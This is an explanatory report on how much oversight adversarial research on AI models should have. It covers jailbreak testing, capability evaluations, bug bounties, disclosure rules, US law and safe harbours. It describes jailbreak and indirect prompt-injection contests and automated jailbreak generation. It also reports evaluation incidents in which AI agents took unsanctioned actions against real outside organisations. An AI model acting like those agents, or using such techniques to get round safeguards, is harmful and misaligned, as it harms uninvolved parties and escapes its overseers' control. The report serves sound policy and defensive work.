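# How much oversight should adversarial research on AI models have? Speed, safety review and disclosure at security startups and AI labs

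## What is adversarial research on AI models, and what does oversight of it consist of?

Adversarial research on AI models means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave in order to learn its weaknesses. The industry also calls it red teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Most of the models are large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Many now also run as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The people who attack these models include the developers' own staff, paid specialists, government scientists and hobbyists. People disagree about how much to check, restrict or delay their work, partly because "oversight" covers several quite different constraints.

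### Safeguards, and why they fail

A safeguard is any measure that limits what users can get from a model. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models, described the common kinds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers train models to refuse malicious requests. They also add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Some also ban malicious users or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope.

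Refusals and classifiers don't remove a model's underlying abilities. A model trained to refuse to help with a weapon may still have learned the relevant chemistry from its training text. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful behaviour. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic reply. By the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

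Some safeguards now take much more effort to break. In two AISI tests six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best defended areas. Progress was slower elsewhere, because a classifier built for one category of request does not cover the others, and because a developer cannot block much in a field full of legitimate questions without obstructing ordinary users. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to protect. Users can easily remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers, and the developer can neither recall the model nor force a fix.

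Newer figures look better for the strongest systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, and it estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. That lower bound applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a well-funded attacker can pay more. Automation can also change the cost of expert labour. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

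### Three kinds of work that go by one name

In safeguard testing, researchers look for ways to get past a model's protections. A method that works is called a jailbreak, and the model's developer is the one who can fix it.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its strongest, often with some safeguards switched off. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the developers' industry body, says the aim is to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for example by helping to develop weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Testers switch safeguards off because they learn about the refusal training when a model refuses, but very little about what an attacker would gain by getting past it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, therefore called it essential that outside evaluators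 get a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse. These evaluations produce measurements, such as AISI's finding in one study that people without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet.

Success in safeguard testing does not establish that kind of result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely comparing that content with what a motivated person could do using a search engine. AISI similarly cautions that its own jailbreak figures do not measure whether the extracted information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

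The remaining kind of work uses a model to look for flaws in other software. Those flaws belong to whoever maintains the software. In February 2026 Anthropic published work on previously unknown software flaws that language models discover, and in July 2026 AISI reported using advanced models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Strictly speaking, this is not adversarial research on a model, but the same teams often do it and cite it in the same arguments.

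In practice the three overlap. An evaluator who cannot get a version of a model without safeguards may have to break the safeguards to measure the capabilities they block. In cybersecurity capability evaluations, evaluators have an agent attack a mock network, and the test becomes a real attack if the agent attacks systems outside that network.

### Who does the work, and to whom they answer

| Who | Typical work | Answers to |
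|---|---|---|
| Laboratory teams | All three kinds | The management of the company whose model they attack |
| Contracted startups and non-profits | Capability evaluations, safeguard testing | Clients, under contract; investors or donors |
| Government institutes | Capability evaluations, safeguard testing | Ministers or a department; developers, under access agreements |
| Academics | Safeguard testing, new test methods | Universities and peer reviewers; the developer's terms of use |
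| Independent hackers | Safeguard testing | Bounty rules, terms of use, the law |
| Rival companies | Tests of competitors' models | Their own management; the competitor's terms of use |

The commercial testers are young companies with large customers. Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026). Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic named its test environment in their accounts of the 2026 agent incidents, so Irregular is paid by the companies it evaluates. Other outside evaluators include METR, which measures how much of a long task an agent can carry out alone, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals.

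Government institutes have more standing, but they too depend on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them on models that developers had supplied with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic has reportedly withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. According to ITPro, AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models.

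By contrast, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits the developers who sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code does not define "sufficient", which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes as a practical obstacle. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

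### The six constraints

Permission and scope determine who may test which model, with what access and within what limits. Access ranges from black-box, where the tester sees only the model's answers, to white-box, where the tester can also see the trained parameters, the architecture and the training data. Vetting and negotiation delay the start of testing, and a tester with too little access may miss a flaw. Hurel and colleagues list theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials as risks of granting access. Scope also protects systems that nobody offered for testing. For example, a bounty for jailbreaking a company's chatbot does not permit testers to probe the company's payroll server.

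A safety review is a check, before a test runs or a result is released, of what harm it could cause. It delays testing in order to stop tests that are themselves dangerous. AISI, for instance, uses proxy tasks when directly testing a model's capacity for large-scale harm would be too risky. It also designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the reports, before the model arrives, so that the checking does not use up days of access. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents. Under these practices, an organisation should complete a structured risk assessment and its leadership should be satisfied with the risk before a run begins, but one assessment may cover many runs, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. How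 long a review takes therefore depends a lot on how an organisation arranges it.

Containment means the technical limits that keep a tested model's actions inside the test environment, and monitoring means watching for actions that get out. Both protect people outside the test, but they take engineering time and can make the test less realistic, because a human attacker has the whole internet to work with. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. In 10 of its 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A general security alert caught this on the fourth day, and staff ended every run within the hour. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

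Rules for handling sensitive findings determine who inside the testing organisation may see a working jailbreak or a dangerous answer. They reduce the chance of a leak, but they slow down colleagues who could check the result or build on it. AISI keeps a named list for each group of staff and gives code names to the companies and to each pre-release test. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security, which suggests that secrecy can also delay fixes.

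Reporting and publication rules govern what information leaves the organisation, and when. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes at once, even if no fix exists. Coordinated disclosure temporarily withholds the flaw from the public and other developers so that attackers cannot use it before it is fixed. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that AISI's red team has worked this way with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reporting attacks and helping to fix them. The case for withholding is weaker for open-weight models, since a fix cannot reach copies already downloaded. Some reporting rules instead get information out sooner. For example, the October practices call for testers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised.

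An outside audit brings in a party with no stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines it as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of the developer's safety and security claims, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Preparing that access takes staff away from other work and creates a security risk. The aim is to stop an organisation from approving its own work without outside scrutiny, and this applies to testers as much as to developers. After its July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

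A project can satisfy one of these constraints and fail another. AISI had permission for its July evaluation, which it ran as a trusted partner able to switch the classifiers off. But the evaluation had no limit on where the agents could go and no monitor built to watch them as they ran.

### The dispute

One argument for fewer constraints is that attackers don't need permission or observe embargoes, so they can exploit any flaw that researchers are too slow to find. Finding flaws also seems to make models safer. AISI credits the improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours partly to companies' greater effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, although the same companies were also adding new layers of safeguards, and the two effects are hard to separate. Testers also have little time before a release. AISI said in 2024 that a light automated assessment took one to two weeks, including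 checking and reporting, and gave low confidence, while the most thorough tests could take several weeks. Waiting two weeks for clearance would reduce the time available for testing. Even Hurel and colleagues, who study the security risk of giving testers access, accept that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research", quoting an earlier paper on model access.

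The argument for oversight is that a tester who turns the safeguards off is running a more dangerous system than any the public can use, and when something goes wrong, the harm may fall on people who never agreed to take part. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this case in an opinion piece, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, he writes, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. His company sells protection against such events, so the count deserves an independent check. The US agencies evidently share the worry, since they aimed their practices particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as reported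 in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. AISI wrote of its own incident that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

These arguments conflict less often than they appear to, and someone could accept both. The complaint about delay is mostly about permission and publication and applies best to safeguard testing, while the worry about harm to outsiders is mostly about containment and review and applies to capability evaluations of agents.

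"Freedom" can also mean two things in this debate, freedom from a vendor's threats to sue or close an account and freedom from one's own safety review. Vendors have a commercial interest in keeping flaws quiet. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and keep to stated rules, removes the threat without making tests less careful. A researcher's own safety review, however, protects people outside the test. A student who jailbreaks a chatbot from a laptop may badly need protection from the vendor and put almost nobody at risk. A startup with a signed contract and an unguarded agent has no lawsuit to fear for running the agreed test, but its own review may be the last check before that agent reaches the internet.

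## Does lighter internal review find flaws sooner?

The case for lighter review is that researchers lose time waiting for permission that attackers don't need. A researcher at a careful organisation may have to write an idea down, wait for a colleague to approve the test, and wait again before telling the model's developer the result.

### The argument from speed

Models don't stay current for long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, came out on 9 July, and the company released a more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A team that needed thirty days to get a test approved would have waited for more than half of those eight weeks. Contractors can have even less time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as a typical turnaround.

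A late finding still has some value. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so reporting a flaw after a model has been replaced can still improve the next one. But the report comes too late for anyone attackers harmed in the meantime.

Small teams probably lose more testing time to sign-off than large ones. A big laboratory can keep a separate group of reviewers, but in a startup of five people the reviewer is likely to be one of the testers, who can't test while she is reading a colleague's plan.

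Reviewers may also forbid the tests that would teach the team most, because they can be blamed for approving a test that harms somebody, while probably nobody will ever know if they forbid one that would have exposed a flaw. The riskiest tests are often the most realistic ones. Irregular argues that simulated cyberattacks are less realistic without internet access. It made this point while explaining how models in one of its tests came to attack a real domain, an incident that also shows why a reviewer might have forbidden the test.

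In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI makes a broader argument for moving quickly. Its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI concludes that this gives defenders an opportunity that "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve", so they should have broad access now. The argument is about flaws in other people's software, but it also applies to jailbreaks when defenders have a head start that they would lose by waiting.

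Companies that organise outside testing argue for having more people look for flaws. In *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by the bug bounty platform HackerOne, the company's Dane Sherrets calls the mindset of outside researchers "an essential complement" to the work of internal teams. Gray Swan, a startup that runs public attack contests, goes further in *Test Safety at Scale*, promising customers that its contestants will discover "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't". Both companies earn money from outside testing, so they have a financial interest in these claims.

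None of these companies asks for an end to internal review. HackerOne and Gray Swan want more people searching for flaws, OpenAI wants defenders to have wide access, and Irregular wants realistic tests and promises much more manual checking of what the models do in them. A developer could agree to all of this and still have a colleague review each risky test before it starts.

### How much does a delay cost?

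Suppose a released model has one serious flaw that nobody has found yet. Defenders find it at a constant rate r, so they have the same small chance of finding it each day and take 1/r days on average. Attackers find it at rate a. After the defenders find it, the developer needs f days to fix it, and review adds d days.

For the fix to arrive in time, the defenders must find the flaw before the attackers do, which has probability r/(r + a). The attackers must then go on missing it for another f + d days, which has probability exp(−a(f + d)). The chance that attackers arrive before the fix is therefore

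1 − [r/(r + a)] · exp(−a(f + d))

This example assumes that attackers take 200 days on average to find the flaw (a = 1/200), defenders take 50 days (r = 1/50), and the fix takes 20 days. These numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between the rows below matter.

| Situation | Chance that attackers arrive before the fix |
|---|---|
| No review | 28% |
| One three-day review | 29% |
| One thirty-day review | 38% |
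| Three-day review before every week-long test | 33% |
| No review, defenders search twice as fast | 20% |
| No review, defenders search half as fast | 40% |
| No review, fix takes 10 days | 24% |

A single three-day review lowers the result by about one percentage point, whether it comes before the search begins or between the finding and the report. Frequent reviews have a larger effect. A team that waits three days before every week-long test, and does nothing useful while it waits, searches on only seven days in ten. This reduces r and lowers the result by more than five points. The US agencies' practices of October 2026 let one risk assessment cover many runs, which would avoid most of this loss.

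How quickly defenders find flaws matters more than a short review delay. Even with no review and instant fixes, attackers would still win one time in five by finding the flaw first. A three-day review does about as much damage as a 7% fall in the rate at which defenders find flaws, and a thirty-day review about as much as a 45% fall. If the paperwork makes a few of the best testers leave, losing them can easily do more damage than the three-day delay.

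Banning a line of research is worse than slowing it down. If a reviewer forbids one kind of test, and there is a one-in-ten chance that only this test would reveal the flaw, then in those cases the defenders never find it and the attackers eventually do. The attackers' overall chance of finding the flaw first rises from 28% to 35%, about seven times the increase caused by a three-day review. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they object to what reviewers forbid than when they object to a few days' delay.

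Delay does more harm when a flaw is easier to find. If both sides search ten times as fast, and attackers need only 20 days on average, their chance is already 71% without review. Three days of review raise it to 75%, and thirty days raise it to 93%. The speed argument for lighter review is strongest for flaws like these, which many people could stumble on. For a well-defended system that takes years to break, even a month of review would change little.

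Review can also save time later. OpenAI pays more for high-quality bug reports because a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps engineers isolate and fix it, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) explains. If three days of checking save the developer three days of trying to reproduce the flaw, the review does not delay the fix.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly the harm that tests themselves can do. In the example, skipping the three-day review lowers the attackers' chance by about one percentage point. So if an unreviewed round of testing had more than about a 1% chance of causing an accident as harmful as the attack, and the review would have prevented that accident, the review would be worth doing. The risk from jailbreaking a chatbot is probably far below that threshold, but the risk from testing an agent with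 open internet access may well be above it.

It also assumes that the developer can fix the flaw, which rules out open-weight models. It assumes that attackers who find the flaw can do harm with it, and that there is only one flaw. If there are thousands, fixing one may barely slow attackers down.

### What public challenges and bounties found

A fair test of lighter review would give similar teams the same model, put some under strict review and others under light review, and count the serious flaws each team found. None of the public programmes described here did that, and such a comparison may not exist. The programmes do show what happens when many people search at once, and what seems to help them.

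Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two attempts to break classifiers that guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic first invited independent jailbreakers to spend two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 it opened an updated version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

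The results do not show that the open week worked better than the invited programme, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers in between to refuse fewer harmless requests, the test had fewer questions, and far more people took part. Anthropic also gave two reasons why the public test was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in real use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. Fast feedback and a fixed target probably also help people looking for flaws in good faith, though the results cannot show by how much.

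The calculation assumes a constant rate of success, which would have spread the successes out, but they came in a late burst. Participants may have been learning as they went. Anthropic also didn't announce its cash prizes until the third day.

Gray Swan's contests were larger and had easier targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored in March and April 2025. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Some attacked through the chat. Others used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to indirect injection.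 In most of its scenarios, the attack had to succeed and also leave no sign in the agent's final reply.

| Programme | Participants | Effort | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited programme | 183 | More than 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public week, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four people passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
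| Gray Swan, agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in prizes | More than 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | $40,000 in prizes | 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models |

Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. Almost 14,000 people tried the system, and Anthropic estimates that together they spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

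About 3% of attempts succeeded in each of the Gray Swan contests, and contestants broke every model they attacked. NIST reports the same for the later contest, whose data CAISI helped to analyse. In that contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues found that for every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts, after they removed exact duplicates. If contestants had been using up a small stock of flaws, the success rate would have fallen. This supports the view that the amount of searching matters, and it also means attackers will not run out of openings soon. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so two people can easily find the same weakness independently.

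When agents are this easy to break, finding the 8,649th successful attack a few days earlier would protect almost nobody. Such a contest is useful to developers because it shows them the general attack strategies and gives them a large set of attacks for testing the next defence. Finding a single flaw sooner matters more in Anthropic's case, where thousands of hours of work produced one universal jailbreak that the developer could hope to fix.

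Testers' skill matters as well as their number. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Specialists working on their own can also find flaws very quickly. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. AISI says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

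AISI approves its experiments in advance, and its testers still find serious flaws within hours of work, so these cases show that a team can have formal review and still be quick. They don't prove that review is harmless, because AISI's staff are professionals and may have had better access than a member of the public. AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak after a six-hour search and reported it to OpenAI, which updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem in the deployed version then prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards held, and lighter review at AISI would not have sped up that check.

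Money seems to attract searchers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bug bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's internal security spending. Sponsors are acting as if this holds for AI. Gray Swan (2025) had paid contestants just over $370,000 across all its challenges by June 2025, and in October 2026 it announced a single challenge worth $300,000 (Gray Swan, *Latest News*). The injection contest now recurs, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further three-week bounty on agents already in commercial use. Reflection, which developed Beam, co-sponsors that bounty and calls it the most realistic yet.

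OpenAI has been more selective about who may look for biological jailbreaks. In 2025 it invited applications from people with relevant experience and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5 that worked on ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions, with only one of the company's apps in scope. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, doubled the reward to $50,000 and required accepted applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcements give no results, so they can't show whether vetting kept out anyone who would have found a jailbreak. The higher reward might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that too few able people were applying.

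Developers can also find flaws faster without recruiting anyone. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about eighty years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and that it would keep searching while the model was in use. Such software doesn't have to wait for a person between attempts. A single review before the search begins would delay it by a few days, however many attempts follow.

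The public programmes work similarly, under rules the organisers set in advance. In the spring 2025 contest, the agents used simulated tools in closed environments, so successful attacks moved no real money and exposed no real patients. Software judged the entries, and AISI's experts were available to hear appeals. For the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the complete data only to AISI and CAISI. They published 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws, which excludes general jailbreaks, lets researchers attack only test accounts they own, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports.

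Rules of this kind take time to write, but contestants wait for them only once. In the spring 2025 contest, they made about 60,000 attempts a day for a month without needing approval for each one.

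## Do access rules, company terms and the law hold researchers back?

Contestants in a public challenge have the developer's permission to attack its model. Someone who tries the same attack from an ordinary account usually doesn't, and the developer can close the account or, in principle, sue. A team can shorten its own safety review, but it can't change these constraints, because the company whose product it is testing sets and enforces them.

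### Company terms and account bans

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven developers. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks, even though researchers were using such attacks to find flaws. A few companies had promised not to sue certain researchers, but most of those promises covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. This was the position in early 2024:

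| Developer | Promise to researchers | Known to have suspended researchers | Appeal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered security research; academic research on model safety added in January 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Covered security research only, with Anthropic the sole judge of good faith | Yes | No |
| Meta | Covered security and privacy flaws only, with Meta the sole judge | No | No |
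| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes, the most often | Yes |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but its policy allowed attacks if the researcher reported harmful results | No | No |

OpenAI widened its promise after reading a draft of the paper, which suggests that some of these gaps were oversights that a company would fix once told about them.

Longpre and colleagues describe only one case of suspension in detail, that of an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the other cases anonymous to protect the researchers, so those cases are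 hard to check.

Bans didn't stop the research. Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of published attacks on commercial models and say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They think the rules changed what people chose to study. Some researchers preferred Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers and had no account to lose. Others tried milder attacks, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know how much they could safely publish. If many people avoid the same kind of test, flaws that only this test would reveal may stay hidden.

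This account comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out people who never started because they feared the consequences, so it may understate the problem. But the people who supplied it were campaigning to change the rules.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same people wrote the brief, and it relies on the same seven-company review, so it adds little independent evidence. By then more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed their open letter asking for a safe harbour.

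Researchers have since gained more ways to get permission, including OpenAI's bounties for safety flaws and biological jailbreaks, but developers still tend to choose the people and the targets. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI vets applicants for its red-teaming network and assigns the work at its own discretion, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in February 2025. Under its terms, as CyberScoop describes them, researchers should do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and should not reveal it to the public or any third party without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

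### What US law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. Many violations are also crimes. It isn't clear how the law applies to someone who has a valid account and types something the developer didn't expect. Longpre and colleagues say only that the analysis is complicated. Their examples of researchers facing legal action come mostly from ordinary computer security. In the AI case they mention, the *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

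In 2022 the Justice Department said federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing.

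It also doesn't clearly cover research on flaws unrelated to security. A researcher might test whether a chatbot discriminates against some job applicants, or whether an image generator will make sexual pictures of real people. Neither problem necessarily involves a security flaw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how its policy applied to AI. In January 2026 CyberScoop reported that HackerOne was turning to an industry scheme because the department had not given further guidance.

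Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, refused in 2024. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that several common techniques don't break section 1201, including using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. Advocates who had campaigned for this clarification wrote the Center's account, and they acknowledge that the clarification falls short of an exemption. Researchers may still break the law if they get around encryption for purposes other than security, and the Office's view doesn't protect them from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

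The decision therefore removed one reason to fear a lawsuit over ordinary jailbreaking, but companies can still ban researchers' accounts. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban may not be violating section 1201, but the company can close that account too.

Companies can't promise researchers protection from every legal risk. They can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and in some places knowingly generating certain images is a crime even for research. They also can't waive the claims of third parties harmed by a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide clear rules, and where appropriate legal protection, for tests that may produce illegal material.

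### Safe harbours and their conditions

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. HackerOne (2026) lists what an adopting company agrees to do:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action against the researcher
- make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research

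Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on authorisation, so a researcher with the company's written permission is in a much stronger position than one who has to argue that an ordinary account allowed the test.

In return, the researcher must act in good faith, disclose flaws responsibly and stay within the programme's scope. The safe harbour covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne tells customers that adopting it doesn't change which systems their programme includes, so if a company leaves its newest model out of scope, the safe harbour does not cover attacks on that model.

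HackerOne's announcement named no AI developer that had adopted the safe harbour. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers choose separately whether to adopt it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. At launch, the safe harbour was a useful template, but there was no evidence that researchers could rely on it when testing the leading models.

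Longpre and colleagues had proposed both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a "technical safe harbour" against account suspensions. Under the latter, a company would reinstate wrongly suspended researchers, hear appeals within a fair time (such as 30 days), and not block research merely because the results might embarrass it. HackerOne's announcement mentions neither appeals nor reinstatement.

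Their proposal also requires researchers to test only the systems in scope and avoid disrupting services, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Hurel and colleagues combine freedom and duty in a similar way for evaluators who work under contract. To reduce the risk that somebody uses a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm, they recommend safe harbour provisions for good-faith research and a requirement that evaluators tell the developer about such abilities within a fixed number of hours.

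### What deeper access reveals and risks

A promise not to sue doesn't give a researcher more access to a model. An ordinary user still can't turn off the classifiers, see the model's internal calculations or try it before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues also use. Google, which supported their report, has an interest in the subject because it decides how much access outside testers get to its models.

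| Level | What evaluators can use | What they may find | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning; also versions without refusal training or with classifiers off | Jailbreaks and the more obvious dangerous abilities | Someone trains a copy on the answers, or a working jailbreak leaks |
| Grey-box | The probability of each possible next word; some internal signals; further training on the evaluator's data; the classifiers' responses | Rare behaviour, abilities that ordinary questions miss, weak points in the classifiers | Someone works out the model's size or design, or bypass strategies leak |
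| White-box | Full access to the model's internal calculations and its classifiers, and more freedom to retrain it | Hidden behaviour, planted backdoors and deliberate underperformance | Someone reconstructs or steals the trained parameters |

The probabilities help because models don't always give the same answer. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks a thousand times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, she can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Further training helps by drawing out abilities that the model normally doesn't show.

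White-box access probably gives the most accurate results, but most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues say outside evaluators have not yet tried it on a closed model. They think developers can already provide grey-box access. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards work, along with known vulnerabilities and classifier scores.

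Hurel and colleagues cover the risks in more detail in an access–risk matrix, which sets seven types of access, such as asking questions, reading the trained parameters and changing them, against risks such as theft and tampering. They rate a risk as high when the access is one of the main means of carrying out an attack and the attack would be much harder without it. In the matrix, permission to change a model's parameters is the most dangerous type overall, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Permission to read the parameters creates a high risk of theft. Asking questions is among the least risky types, but it still gets a high rating for jailbreaks.

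That last rating needs some care because safeguard testers are there to find jailbreaks. The danger is that a jailbreak leaks before the developer fixes it, so it is more sensible to protect the finding than to forbid testers' questions. Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

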